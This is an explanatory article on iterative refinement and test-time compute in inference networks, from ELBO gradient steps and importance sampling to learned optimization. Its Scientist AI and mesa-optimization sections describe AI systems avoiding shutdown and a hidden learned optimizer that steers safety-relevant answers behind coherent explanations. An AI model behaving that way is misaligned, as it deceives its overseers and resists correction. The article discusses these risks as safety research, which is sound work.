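# Iterative refinement and test-time compute in probabilistic inference networks

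## Inference networks and test-time compute

An inference network is a neural network trained to return probabilities, or random samples, for any question in its domain. Its outputs approximate the answers that Bayesian statistics would give if the full calculation were feasible. The simplest design computes a probability from the question in a single pass, with a fixed number of arithmetic steps. Test-time compute is any computation a trained system does on a question beyond that single pass. It includes both adjusting a first estimate with a few steps of numerical optimization and having a language model write ten pages of reasoning before it answers.

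### Bayesian inference and its cost

Suppose someone finds the lawn wet in the morning and wants to know whether it rained. Rain falls on 20% of nights. A timer runs the sprinkler on 30% of nights, whatever the weather, and the grass gets wet if either happens. Rain and sprinkler together then have a probability of 0.06, rain alone 0.14, the sprinkler alone 0.24, and neither 0.56. Wet grass rules out the last case. The other three add up to 0.44, of which the two with rain make up 0.20, so the probability of rain is 0.20/0.44, or about 45%. Written as Bayes' rule:

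P(rain | wet) = P(wet | rain) × P(rain) / P(wet)

The 20% is the prior. P(wet | rain), which equals 1 here, is the likelihood. The 45% is the posterior, the probability after taking the data into account. If the person then learns that the sprinkler ran, the posterior probability of rain drops back to 20%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass.

The denominator is the hardest term to compute. Finding P(wet) requires adding up the probabilities of every way the grass could have become wet. Two possible causes make four combinations, thirty make more than a billion, and three hundred make more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most real questions also leave nearly all the relevant variables unstated, and an exact answer has to sum over every combination of their values. Good algorithms exploit the fact that most variables depend directly on only a few others.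 They do well on sparse problems, but the computation required by the standard exact methods still grows exponentially as the dependencies get denser.

Statisticians therefore approximate the posterior, usually with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each possible explanation in proportion to its posterior probability. It is accurate given enough steps, but it has to start from scratch for every new dataset.

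### Moving the cost into training

Amortized inference pays most of that cost once, in training, so that each later question needs only a quick pass through a network. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, credit the idea to work by Gershman and Goodman in 2014. A common recipe needs only a simulator. The training program draws parameters θ from the prior, simulates data y from them, and passes y to the network, which outputs a probability distribution q(θ | y). The program then scores that distribution by the probability it gave to the true θ and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss:

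L = −E[log q(θ | y)]

This loss is lowest when q equals the posterior. In the lawn example, 10,000 simulated nights would produce about 4,400 wet mornings, about 2,000 of them after rain. The loss over those wet mornings is lowest when the predicted probability of rain is 2,000/4,400, the same 45%, and the network reaches this value without listing the combinations.

Whether training a network saves time overall depends on the problem and on how often the network is used. In *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure*, Habermann, Radev and colleagues (2026) modelled how closely 15 expert annotators agreed when they outlined skin lesions in 2,394 images. Training took about an hour and a half on a desktop graphics card. The trained network then drew 4,000 posterior samples in about 2 seconds, while Stan, a standard sampling program, needed about 13 minutes for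 the equivalent. At that rate, training saves time overall after roughly seven refits. On a far smaller problem, the effect of coaching on test scores in eight schools, Stan was about as fast as the trained network, so amortization gained nothing.

*Near-instantaneous Atmospheric Retrievals and Model Comparison with FASTER* (2025) describes a network that infers the properties of exoplanet atmospheres. Training the network takes about as much computation as one run of nested sampling, a traditional method in astronomy, and the network can then analyze each new observation in milliseconds.

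Most such networks work for only one statistical model or a narrow family of models. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) give the network a description of the model along with the data, so one trained network handles different priors, likelihoods and numbers of observations.

Amortized inference loses some accuracy. Shreshtth and colleagues warn that amortized estimates deteriorate when the real data come from a process unlike the simulated one. Even when the two processes match, a one-pass estimate can be worse than the best estimate of the same form, a difference known as the amortization gap. Ko and Domke found that their network becomes more accurate with importance sampling, an optional step that is a modest form of test-time compute. The step draws samples from the network's estimate and reweights each one by how well it fits the actual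 model.

### What happens in one forward pass

Most large networks today are transformers. A transformer takes its input as a series of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words and in a statistical problem may be single observations. Each token becomes a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. Within a layer, attention mixes information between tokens. A small network then multiplies each list by a matrix of learned weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. After the last layer, the network converts the result into an output, such as a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers are called the network's activations, or hidden state.

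The designers fix the number of layers in advance. A longer input requires more total arithmetic, but the number of sequential steps is the same for easy and hard questions.

In practice, inference can easily take several passes. The annotator effects in the skin-lesion model depend on one another, so the network of Habermann and colleagues draws them one at a time, each conditioned on those already drawn, which takes fifteen passes. The structure of the statistical model determines the number of passes in this case, but in the methods below, the designers or the network itself can continue for as long as the improvement in the answer seems worth the extra computation.

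### Four ways to spend more computation on a question

To refine an estimate, the system produces a first answer and then applies an improving step several times, feeding each new estimate back in. The step can be a formula that the designers wrote, such as a small move in the direction that raises a stated score, or another pass through a network whose input includes its own last output. In the lawn example, a first guess of 30% would go back in with the observation that the grass is wet and come out closer to 45%.

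**Looping on hidden states.** A looped network runs the same layers repeatedly before it outputs anything. In this version, each pass feeds back the hidden state, which is a long list of numbers with no fixed translation into words. Engineers normally get varied attempts from a language model by sampling different tokens, but a network has no tokens to sample while it reasons in continuous numbers. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) starts from this problem.

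**Sampling and selecting.** The network answers the same question several times, with some randomness so that the runs differ. In the simplest versions, nothing is fed back into the network. A rule then picks among the candidate answers. The rule may be a majority vote or a scorer, which is a learned function that rates each candidate. Drawing N candidates and keeping the one with the highest rating is called best-of-N, and its results depend on the scorer. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) focuses on the scorer's calibration: of the candidates rated 80% likely to be right, about 80% should be right. The paper reports better calibration and better selection from a scorer that evaluates the candidates together.

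Another variant scores attempts before they are finished. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats it as a separate category because the scores determine which partial attempts get more computation. The scorer therefore influences which candidates are produced as well as which one is selected.

A language model using chain of thought writes intermediate steps as text before it answers. It runs one forward pass per token and adds each new token to the input for the next pass. Later passes can therefore build on written intermediate results, which a person can read.

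A model often decides how long its chain of thought is by emitting a special marker when it finishes reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls this "internal scaling", where the model adjusts how much it generates to the difficulty of the task. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, which lets designers control the length instead. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the end marker early, and the model has to give its current best answer. To lengthen it, the software suppresses the marker and can append "Wait", after which the model continues reasoning.

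Researchers usually divide these methods into sequential and parallel ones. *Chronos* (2026), for example, contrasts refining solutions or lengthening chains of thought with sampling many attempts. Refinement, looping and written reasoning are all sequential because each step depends on the result of the one before, so more computation means more steps that must run in order. Adding independent samples does not increase that number, since they can run at the same time. A system can use both approaches, for example by writing 64 chains of thought and taking a vote on their conclusions.

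### The Scientist AI proposal

Most users of inference networks choose between one pass and many based on speed and accuracy. In Scientist AI, a design proposed by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the choice is also a safety question. The design responds to the worry that AI systems which pursue goals tend to acquire dangerous subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown, whatever the original goal was. Scientist AI would instead predict and explain without having goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

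The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories, in the form of statements about what causes what, and weights each theory T by its posterior probability given the data D. That weight is proportional to the theory's prior times its likelihood. The prior favours brevity and halves with every extra bit it takes to state the theory, so ten additional bits cost a factor of 1,024. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns a probability, which ideally is an average over all the theories:

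P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D), summed over every theory T

If two theories carry equal weight, and one implies that an action will certainly do harm while the other implies that it will do none, the correct probability of harm is 50%. A system that had settled on one of the theories would return 0% or 100%. Nobody can compute the full sum over theories, so the inference machine is a neural network that approximates it, an inference network in the sense used above. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05.

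*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a system would have no goals. It divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and proposes keeping the intelligence while reducing the other two. The inference machine can only output probabilities, and it keeps no memory between queries. Its training is also consequence-invariant: no update to the network depends on what happens in the world after people use its answers. A network trained this way could still predict what a liar will do without preferring that outcome, much as the laws of physics predict an orbit.

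The 2025 paper already suggests going beyond a single pass by refining predictions at run time, and likens this to chain of thought and to the tree search in the Go program AlphaGo. In the current version, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the network either answers directly or averages over written statements proposed by a second network, the Explainer. But the 2025 paper also counts scarce computation among its safeguards, arguing that a network with barely enough capacity to predict well would lose accuracy if it used any for a hidden plan. This safeguard is in tension with run-time refinement, because every additional pass makes computation less scarce.

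The hidden plan in that argument is an example of internal optimization, in which a network searches within its own activations for ways to achieve an objective that it learned in training and that nobody programmed. This definition adapts the one in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), where a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score high on an objective represented inside it, however purposeful it looks from outside.

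Consequence-invariant training removes one reason for a network to develop goals about the world, but it does not rule out search, and training will favour search where it improves predictions. The 2026 paper therefore lists as a remaining concern an optimizer hidden in the network's weights that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. However, it argues that training would penalize the coordinated errors this requires. It remains unclear whether refining, looping, sampling or reasoning at length gives such an optimizer the computation that a fixed budget per answer was meant to deny it, and how much accuracy a system loses without these methods.

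## Refining a probability estimate for one question

Refinement is the easiest of the four methods to analyse because, in its standard form, every step raises a score with an explicit formula. This score also precisely defines the accuracy that a one-pass network loses.

### The evidence lower bound

Let x be the data, z the unknown quantity, and q(z) the network's estimate of the posterior p(z | x). The usual measure of the distance between the two is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

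KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z | x)]

Here E_q means an average over draws from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

A program cannot minimize this quantity directly, since the formula contains the unknown posterior. But for any z, Bayes' rule gives log p(x) = log p(x, z) − log p(z | x). Adding and subtracting log q(z), then averaging over draws from q, turns this into:

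log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z)] + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term on the right is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Computing it takes only the prior, the likelihood and q. The left side is the logarithm of the evidence, the denominator in Bayes' rule, and does not depend on q. Any change to q that raises the ELBO therefore lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The ELBO can never exceed log p(x), and the gap between them is the KL divergence.

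Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split this shortfall in two. Many networks can output only distributions of one form, such as a normal distribution with independent components. If q* is the best distribution of that form for the question at hand, then:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q* ‖ p) + [KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p)]

The first term is the approximation gap. For example, no single normal distribution can match a posterior with two separate peaks, however long a program adjusts it. The bracketed term is the amortization gap, which comes from using one network for every question instead of optimizing for this one.

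### A worked example

Suppose z has the prior N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An instrument measures z with noise that also has variance 1, and it reads x = 2. The prior and the reading carry equal weight, so the posterior is N(1, 1/2), with its mean halfway between 0 and 2.

A network outputs N(0.6, 1/2), which has the right variance but a mean that is 0.4 too low. When two normal distributions share a variance, the KL divergence is the squared difference of their means divided by twice that variance, here 0.4² / 1 = 0.16 nats. The log evidence is −2.27, so the ELBO is −2.43. Since the posterior is normal, the approximation gap is zero and the full 0.16 nats is amortization gap.

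The slope of the ELBO with respect to the mean m is (2 − m) − m. The first term pulls the estimate towards the reading, and the second pulls it back towards the prior. At m = 0.6 the slope is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, so a step of size 0.25 adds 0.2 to m.

| Steps taken | Mean | Slope there | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

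Each step halves the distance between the estimated mean and the posterior mean, and cuts the gap to a quarter. A step size of 0.5 would reach the posterior mean in one step, while any size above 1 would move the estimate further away each time. The calculation uses only the reading, the prior and the size of the noise, not the posterior mean itself.

### The size of the gap in trained networks

Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in variational autoencoders, each of which consists of two networks trained together. One network generates an image from a short list of hidden numbers, and the other, the encoder, infers those numbers from the image. For each image, the researchers optimized a separate distribution until its ELBO stopped improving, which gave q*. They estimated log p(x) with much more sampling. The results below are for encoders that output independent normal distributions.

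| Training images | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap grew fastest as the images became harder. A more flexible distribution cut the approximation gap on the photographs to 1.60, but the amortization gap there was even larger, at 42.12. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap to 1.11 on the digits and 3.09 on the clothing, so some of the loss comes from limited capacity, and designers can recover that part without extra computation per question.

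*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) suggests richer families of distributions to reduce the approximation gap, and better optimization for each data point to reduce the amortization gap. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues against closing the amortization gap during training, because an overly expressive encoder hurts generalization, and limiting its capacity keeps both networks from overfitting the training set. This argument applies to training; once the generating network is fixed, a higher ELBO still means an estimate closer to that network's posterior.

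### Gradient steps from the network's first guess

The calculation in the worked example is an instance of semi-amortized inference. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) uses the term for models that access the objective itself when they produce an answer, typically over several iterations. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, built the refinement into training as well:

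1. The encoder reads the data and outputs the parameters λ of a distribution, such as its means and variances.
2. The program replaces λ with λ + α × (slope of the ELBO at λ), where α is the step size, and does this K times.
3. In training, the program works out how the final ELBO depends on the weights of both networks, tracing the dependence back through all K steps, and adjusts the weights accordingly.

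Earlier hybrids skipped the tracing in the third step and trained the encoder on a separate objective. The tracing takes a lot of computation because every training update has to go back through the generating network several times.

On synthetic sequences from a known model, the lowest achievable loss was about 19.63 nats. A one-pass encoder reached 21.77, and 20 gradient steps from a random start reached 22.33. Combining the two gave a loss of 20.13, which removed about three quarters of the encoder's excess over the minimum.

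The gains on real data were smaller. Kim and colleagues trained models on questions and answers from Yahoo and compared the models' perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each point. Perplexity was 62.5 for the one-pass version, 62.7 and 62.3 for the two earlier hybrids, 61.6 for an ordinary language model with no hidden variables, and 60.4 for the semi-amortized version with 20 steps. On images of handwritten characters, 20 steps lowered the loss from 90.43 to 90.05 nats.

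The same paper tested what happens when the number of steps at test time differs from the number in training. With no refinement at test time, the semi-amortized text model had a perplexity of 62.0, so the refinement steps accounted for most of its advantage over the one-pass version. Running more steps than in training brought no improvement. Unless the researchers limited the size of the gradients, the model came to rely too heavily on refinement and the encoder's first guesses were poor. Designers who train a network with refinement and later switch it off to save computation may therefore get a worse one-pass network than they could have had.

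In *Brain-like variational inference*, Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024) removed the encoder and computed the whole estimate by gradient steps on the ELBO. They report better results on unfamiliar kinds of images than hybrids that combine an encoder with refinement. Predictive coding, one of the older models they build on, is a neuroscience model of perception whose update rule reduces to (2 − m) − m in the worked example.

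All these procedures score an estimate by how well it fits data already collected. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested a different score on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. Before each action, the program simulated future steps, measured how consistent the model's predictions were along the way, and adjusted the agent's estimate of its current state to improve that consistency. Looking one step ahead made the estimate of the current state more accurate. In a 3D navigation task, looking eight steps ahead barely changed the current estimate but improved later ones, because the agent moved towards places that its model represented better.

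The longer look-ahead had turned refinement into a way of influencing behaviour, even though no one had added a planning module. In a system meant only to predict, the score should therefore depend on the data and the model, not on the consequences of the answer.

### Learned update rules

A fixed step size suits some questions better than others. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, replaced the fixed rule with a network f, which receives the current estimate and the slope of the ELBO and outputs the next estimate:

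λ_{t+1} = f(slope of the ELBO at λ_t, λ_t)

The ordinary gradient step is one function that f could learn. In another version, the network receives the two errors that make up the slope separately. At m = 0.6 in the worked example, the mismatch with the reading is 1.4 and the mismatch with the prior is 0.6. This version did better when few steps were available, which makes sense because combining the errors into a slope loses information. Training determines only the steps, and the designers still choose the score.

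The one-pass encoder is a special case of iterative refinement. If every question starts from the same initial estimate, the errors at the first step are a shifted and rescaled copy of the data, so one step of the learned rule does the same job as an encoder.

Marino and colleagues trained the rule with 16 steps on digit images. It reached better estimates faster than conventional optimizers, and the estimates stayed stable over hundreds of steps. Compared with one-pass encoders of similar design, it lowered the loss from 84.14 to 83.84 nats on the digits and from 5.82 to 5.64 bits per input value on CIFAR-10 photographs. The largest gain was on RCV1, a collection of news stories with a large vocabulary, where perplexity fell from 323 to 285.

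*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to learned optimizers, which are networks that output updates for another model's weights. It also covered in-context learning, where a transformer reads labelled examples along with a question and makes a prediction without changing any weights. In the in-context version, each step takes the previous prediction and a fresh batch of examples. One test used digit images with scrambled pixels and reassigned labels, so the network had to work out the labelling from the examples. The error rate fell from 24.9% after one step to 12.4% after five and 9.7% after ten.

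Those figures overstate the value of computation alone, because ten steps also use ten times as many examples. In practice, taking several steps lets the network use more data than fits in one pass. Attention compares every example with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the batch size. Ten batches of 100 examples need about 100,000 comparisons, while a single pass over all 1,000 would need about a million.

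More steps did not always help. A network trained on tasks from the ImageNet photo collection and tested on CIFAR-10 had error rates of 19.4%, 15.0% and 15.9% after one, five and ten steps. When the task was to work out the causal order of 20 variables in nonlinear systems unlike those in training, the error fell from 0.51 to 0.33 after five steps and then rose to 0.61 after ten. Mittal and colleagues train the network only to improve the prediction at the next step, and they acknowledge that this can be suboptimal over several steps. The in-context version also has no ELBO available when it makes a prediction, so the procedure cannot detect when a step has made the prediction worse.

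### Correcting the estimate with importance weights

Importance sampling, the optional step that improved Ko and Domke's network, leaves the network's estimate as it is and corrects the samples drawn from it. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, applied it to signals from merging black holes. Their network, DINGO, reads the detector data and draws possible values for the masses, spins, distance and other properties of the source. Each draw z_i then gets a weight:

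w_i = p(x | z_i) × p(z_i) / q(z_i | x)

Each draw's weight is its likelihood times its prior, divided by the probability density that the network gave to that draw. Draws that the network produced too rarely therefore get larger weights than those it produced too often. In the worked example, a draw at z = 1.6 counts 3.6 times as much as a draw at z = 0, and the weighting moves the average from 0.6 to 1. The mean weight also estimates the evidence p(x).

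If a few draws carry most of the weight, the sample is worth much less than its size suggests. The effective number of samples is:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Dividing by the number of draws gives the sample efficiency, which would be 100% for a perfect network and is about 73% in the worked example.

Over 42 real events, DINGO's median efficiency was 10.9% with one physical model of the waves and 4.4% with a slower one. At 10.9%, the 100,000 draws that Dax and colleagues used per event are equivalent to about 10,900 exact draws. For one event, GW151012, the correction reduced the largest disagreement with a conventional sampler on any parameter from 0.053 to 0.002 nats. With the slower model, the analysis took about ten hours per event, while standard samplers would have taken several months.

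A low efficiency is also a warning sign. When Dax and colleagues gave the network a stretch of data with a detector glitch and no signal, the efficiency dropped to about 0.001%. It was about 0.01% for data they had corrupted to mislead the network.

A poor first guess makes the correction slow. *Swift sky localization of gravitational waves using deep learning seeded importance sampling* (2021) had already used the method to turn a network's rough sky maps into exact ones, and found that some of the maps were too crude for it to work efficiently. In *BilbyFlow* (2026), Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues report a network that draws thousands of samples in about a second. However, the median time to obtain 10,000 corrected samples was 17 minutes on 16 processor cores, and the slowest event took 35 hours, so nearly all the computation goes into the correction. The process can still be faster than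 a conventional method, which took about four hours on an event that *BilbyFlow* completed in 30 minutes.

BilbyFlow's median efficiency was 7% on 38 real events. It exceeded 1%, which the researchers consider good, on 29 of them. On simulated signals the median was 1.49%. Pinchbeck and colleagues suggest that the signals detectors pick up tend to be ones the network handles well.

One proposal for difficult events is to fine-tune the network on the event itself for as few as ten gradient steps before drawing the samples. In the worked example, the two gradient steps from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the efficiency from 73% to 98%. The sample weights still correct towards the same posterior, so fine-tuning changes only the amount of computation needed.

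This guarantee holds only if the network gives some probability to every region where the posterior does. The training loss in the previous section, −E[log q], encourages this by heavily penalizing a network that gives the true value almost no probability. The ELBO instead mainly penalizes probability placed where the posterior has little, so maximizing it can fit one of two peaks and miss the other. Fine-tuning with the ELBO could therefore raise the efficiency while narrowing the coverage.

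The measured efficiency can be high even when the network misses part of the posterior. Suppose the posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks and the network reproduces only one of them, but does so perfectly. Every draw then gets the same weight, so the measured efficiency is 100%, even though half of the posterior is missing and the estimated evidence is half its true value. Cremer and colleagues likewise warn that the spread of the weights is an unreliable guide when the network misses a peak.

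### Convergence and checking

The methods differ in where additional computation leads and in what someone would need to verify the result.

| Method | Result with unlimited computation | Needed for a check |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps on the ELBO | A local maximum, at best q*, so the approximation gap remains | Prior, likelihood and the density of q |
| Learned update rule using the ELBO | No guaranteed limit, though stable in the tests by Marino and colleagues | The same |
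| Predictions fed back without a score | No guaranteed limit, and sometimes a worse answer | Similar questions with known answers |
| Importance sampling | The exact posterior of the stated model, if q covers all of it | Prior, likelihood, the density of q, and separate evidence of coverage |

Comparing ELBOs shows which of two estimates for the same question is better, but measuring how far the better one is from the posterior requires log p(x). Importance sampling also estimates log p(x), so it is the stronger check where it applies.

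An exact posterior can still be inaccurate if the model behind it is wrong. Pinchbeck and colleagues checked how often the true values fell inside the ranges from their corrected samples. They fell inside as often as they should when the noise was simulated to match the model. With real detector noise, the ranges were slightly too narrow in the extreme tails because the standard noise model is not quite right, which more samples would not fix.

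Black-hole mergers suit these methods because physicists can calculate the likelihood of a signal. For most questions put to a system like Scientist AI, such as whether a drug is safe, nobody can write down a likelihood. A second network would have to estimate it, and any check based on that estimate would be affected by the second network's errors.

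## Optimization written into the procedure and optimization learned by the network

In most of the methods above, designers chose the score that refinement improves, whereas in internal optimization, training produces the objective. Hubinger and colleagues gave the standard account of how this might happen.

### How training could produce an optimizer

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training algorithm the base optimizer and the loss it minimizes the base objective. A trained network that itself runs a search is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to compare options is its mesa-objective. This internal optimization is also called mesa-optimization.

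The two objectives can differ because training selects a network for its outputs, regardless of the criterion that produced them. For example, an agent might learn to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, an agent that seeks doors earns the same rewards as one that seeks red things. In a maze with blue doors and some other red object, an agent that seeks red things would navigate competently to the red object instead of a door.

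Training may even favour the wrong objective if pursuing it takes less computation. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people care directly about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who had to work out how a stubbed toe affects its chances of reproducing twenty years later would need far more reasoning than one who dislikes pain.

Hubinger and colleagues list several conditions that make learned search more likely, starting with a varied task. In their toy model, training meets N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Producing a network that can do x bits of search costs f(x) of those bits, and training spreads the remainder over the N situations. Each situation then receives:

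(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search ability takes ten bits of training. With 5 situations, ready-made rules provide 200 bits per situation, while spending everything on search would provide only 100. With 100 situations, the rules provide 10 bits per situation and search still provides 100. Search provides more than the rules once there are more than ten situations.

The model also caps x, because a network has limited computation per answer. If one forward pass allowed 20 bits of search, each of the 100 situations would get 28 bits, and further passes could raise that figure towards 100. Hubinger and colleagues stress that the model rests on questionable simplifications, but it shows why test-time compute matters to the argument.

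Pressure towards short descriptions also favours learned optimization. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general path-finding algorithm, so training that favours compact solutions might find the algorithm even if the network is trained on only one maze. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without an explicit penalty on complexity.

A penalty on running time has the opposite effect, since it favors rules worked out in training over search at run time. Memory weakens that penalty, because a network that can store intermediate results and return to them has longer to compute. However, if search still arises, the penalty also favors proxy objectives that are quick to compute.

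Larger networks can represent more algorithms, including search. But training proceeds by small improvements, so it can reach a search algorithm only if partial versions of it already improve performance. Tasks that involve people also raise the risk of learned optimization, because people plan, and a network that predicts them may acquire planning machinery that it can reuse. This applies to Scientist AI even though it only predicts, since people wrote much of the text it would learn from.

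The remaining condition is that the designers have not built in search. If a program already contains a strong search procedure, the network inside it should gain less from learning another.

### Objections to a definition by internal structure

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal workings because behaviour alone can mislead. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because only its designer performed a search. The essay *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* objects that people are supposed to be the prime example of mesa-optimizers but would fail this test, since most human optimization is implicit.

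Harmful behaviour does not require search either. A small network trained to collect keys and open chests with them could learn simply to move to the nearest key if chests were plentiful and keys scarce in training. Where keys are plentiful, it would keep collecting keys it does not need, just as a planner whose objective was to collect keys would.

Evan Hubinger defended the structural definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, arguing that nobody can estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer without knowing what one looks like. The 2019 paper concedes that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

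A structural definition can also become too broad. *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) describes ordinary attention in terms of an energy function, a quantity that a system lowers as it settles. If lowering some function were enough to make a network an optimizer, every transformer would be one. Hubinger and colleagues avoid this by also requiring a search over options. But they acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to decide whether a given network is one.

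Behavioural definitions do not depend on a network's internal workings. One proposal in the LessWrong discussion of the same essay is to use the intentional stance, treating a network as having a goal when this helps to interpret what it does, whether or not it searches. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* distinguishes mesa-search, which requires an internal search algorithm, from the broader category of mesa-control, which covers any effective steering towards an objective.

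*The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances. The gradient steps in the previous section's example qualify because they bring the estimated mean to 1 from any starting point, and disturbing the estimate along the way only delays this. It is unclear whether a formula that returned 1 immediately would count, since it would have no path to disturb.

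Harmless arithmetic can count as an optimizing system under this definition. So it matters whether a predictor's target is an accurate estimate or some effect of its answer on the outside world.

### Three questions about an iterated system

A program with a loop can combine parts that people wrote with parts that training produced, so we learn little about the risk by calling the whole program an optimizer. We learn more by asking whether people wrote the update rule and the objective or training produced them, and whether a person can inspect each step. Inspecting a step means reading the intermediate result in terms of the original question and seeing why it changed.

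TreeQN, a game-playing network that Hubinger and colleagues cite, contains a tree search that its designers wrote, but the positions in the tree are lists of learned numbers. A person can therefore follow the search procedure without knowing which situations those numbers represent.

The answers also depend on how the analyst divides the system into components. Mittal and colleagues divide it into one part that summarizes the examples for a task and another that answers the query. They point out that any computation in the first part could be done in the second instead. When a transformer does both jobs in one forward pass, it is hard to tell which activations belong to which part.

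Gradient ascent on a likelihood is the clearest case of optimization written into the procedure. To infer the properties of merging black holes, physicists wrote the likelihood and a programmer wrote the update step, and anyone can recompute both. In a variational autoencoder, the designers chose the form of the objective, but the decoder computes the likelihood using parameters learned in training.

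With **a learned update rule**, the designers still choose the score, but the network learns the steps for improving it during training. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to simulated robots. The network refines a distribution over the robot's actions, and the score includes a learned estimate of future reward. When the researchers replaced the reward estimator used in training with a different one, the network still moved towards actions that the new estimator rated highly.

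That substitution is a useful test of whether the network uses the slope, because the network also receives the robot's state and could in principle have memorized good actions instead. A rule that adapts to a new objective is at least partly following the slope.

The better optimizer was also more prone to exploit errors in the estimated reward. To limit this, the researchers used two estimators and subtracted a multiple of their disagreement from their average. If the two return 10 and 6, the usual penalty gives a cautious value of 6, and the stronger penalty they needed gives 3.

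**Monte Carlo tree search** is the procedure in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. One network suggests promising moves and another, the value network, estimates the chance of winning from a given position. The search repeatedly walks down a tree of possible continuations, evaluates a new position at the end, and updates the average rating of every move on the path. At each branch it chooses the move with the highest value of:

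Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average rating so far, P is the first network's preference for it, n is the number of times the search has visited it, N is the total number of visits to all moves at that branch, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with Q = 0.55, P = 0.6 and 80 visits scores 0.62. A move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.3 and only 20 visits scores 0.64, so the search visits the second move next, even though its average rating is lower. After many rounds, the program plays the move with the most visits.

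Programmers wrote this rule, and the rules of Go define the objective. But the search can rarely play every line to the end, so it relies on a learned estimate of the objective. A person can read every position, visit count and rating in the tree, but these don't explain why the value network rated a position 0.7.

**Energy-based transformers** take learning of the objective further. The network of Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, reads a context x together with a candidate prediction ŷ and returns a single number, the energy E. A lower energy means a better match. To predict the next word, the program starts from random numbers and repeatedly moves the candidate downhill:

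ŷ_{i+1} = ŷ_i − α × (slope of E with respect to ŷ_i)

During training, the program compares the final candidate with the correct answer and traces the error back through all the steps to adjust the network. The designers wrote the search, and training produced the objective it follows. A person can read each intermediate prediction and its energy but cannot see what makes an energy low.

Gladstone and colleagues interpret the energy as an unnormalized probability, with probability proportional to e^(−E), which would make a candidate with energy 2 about 20 times as probable as one with energy 5. However, the training loss evaluates only the final candidate, so it does not directly force the energies to have this meaning. *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (2026) applies a similar method to small logic and graph problems and notes that a low energy does not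 guarantee a correct answer.

Taking more steps and choosing among several candidates improved these models' performance on unfamiliar text by up to 29%, while a standard transformer had no way to spend more computation on a single token. The improvement depended on how training had shaped the energy. On one set of bracket-matching problems, extra steps alone improved perplexity by 7.2%, and also choosing the lowest-energy candidate raised the improvement to 18.7%. For a model trained without random variation in the step size, extra steps alone worsened perplexity by 1.5%, and the two together improved it by 0.2%.

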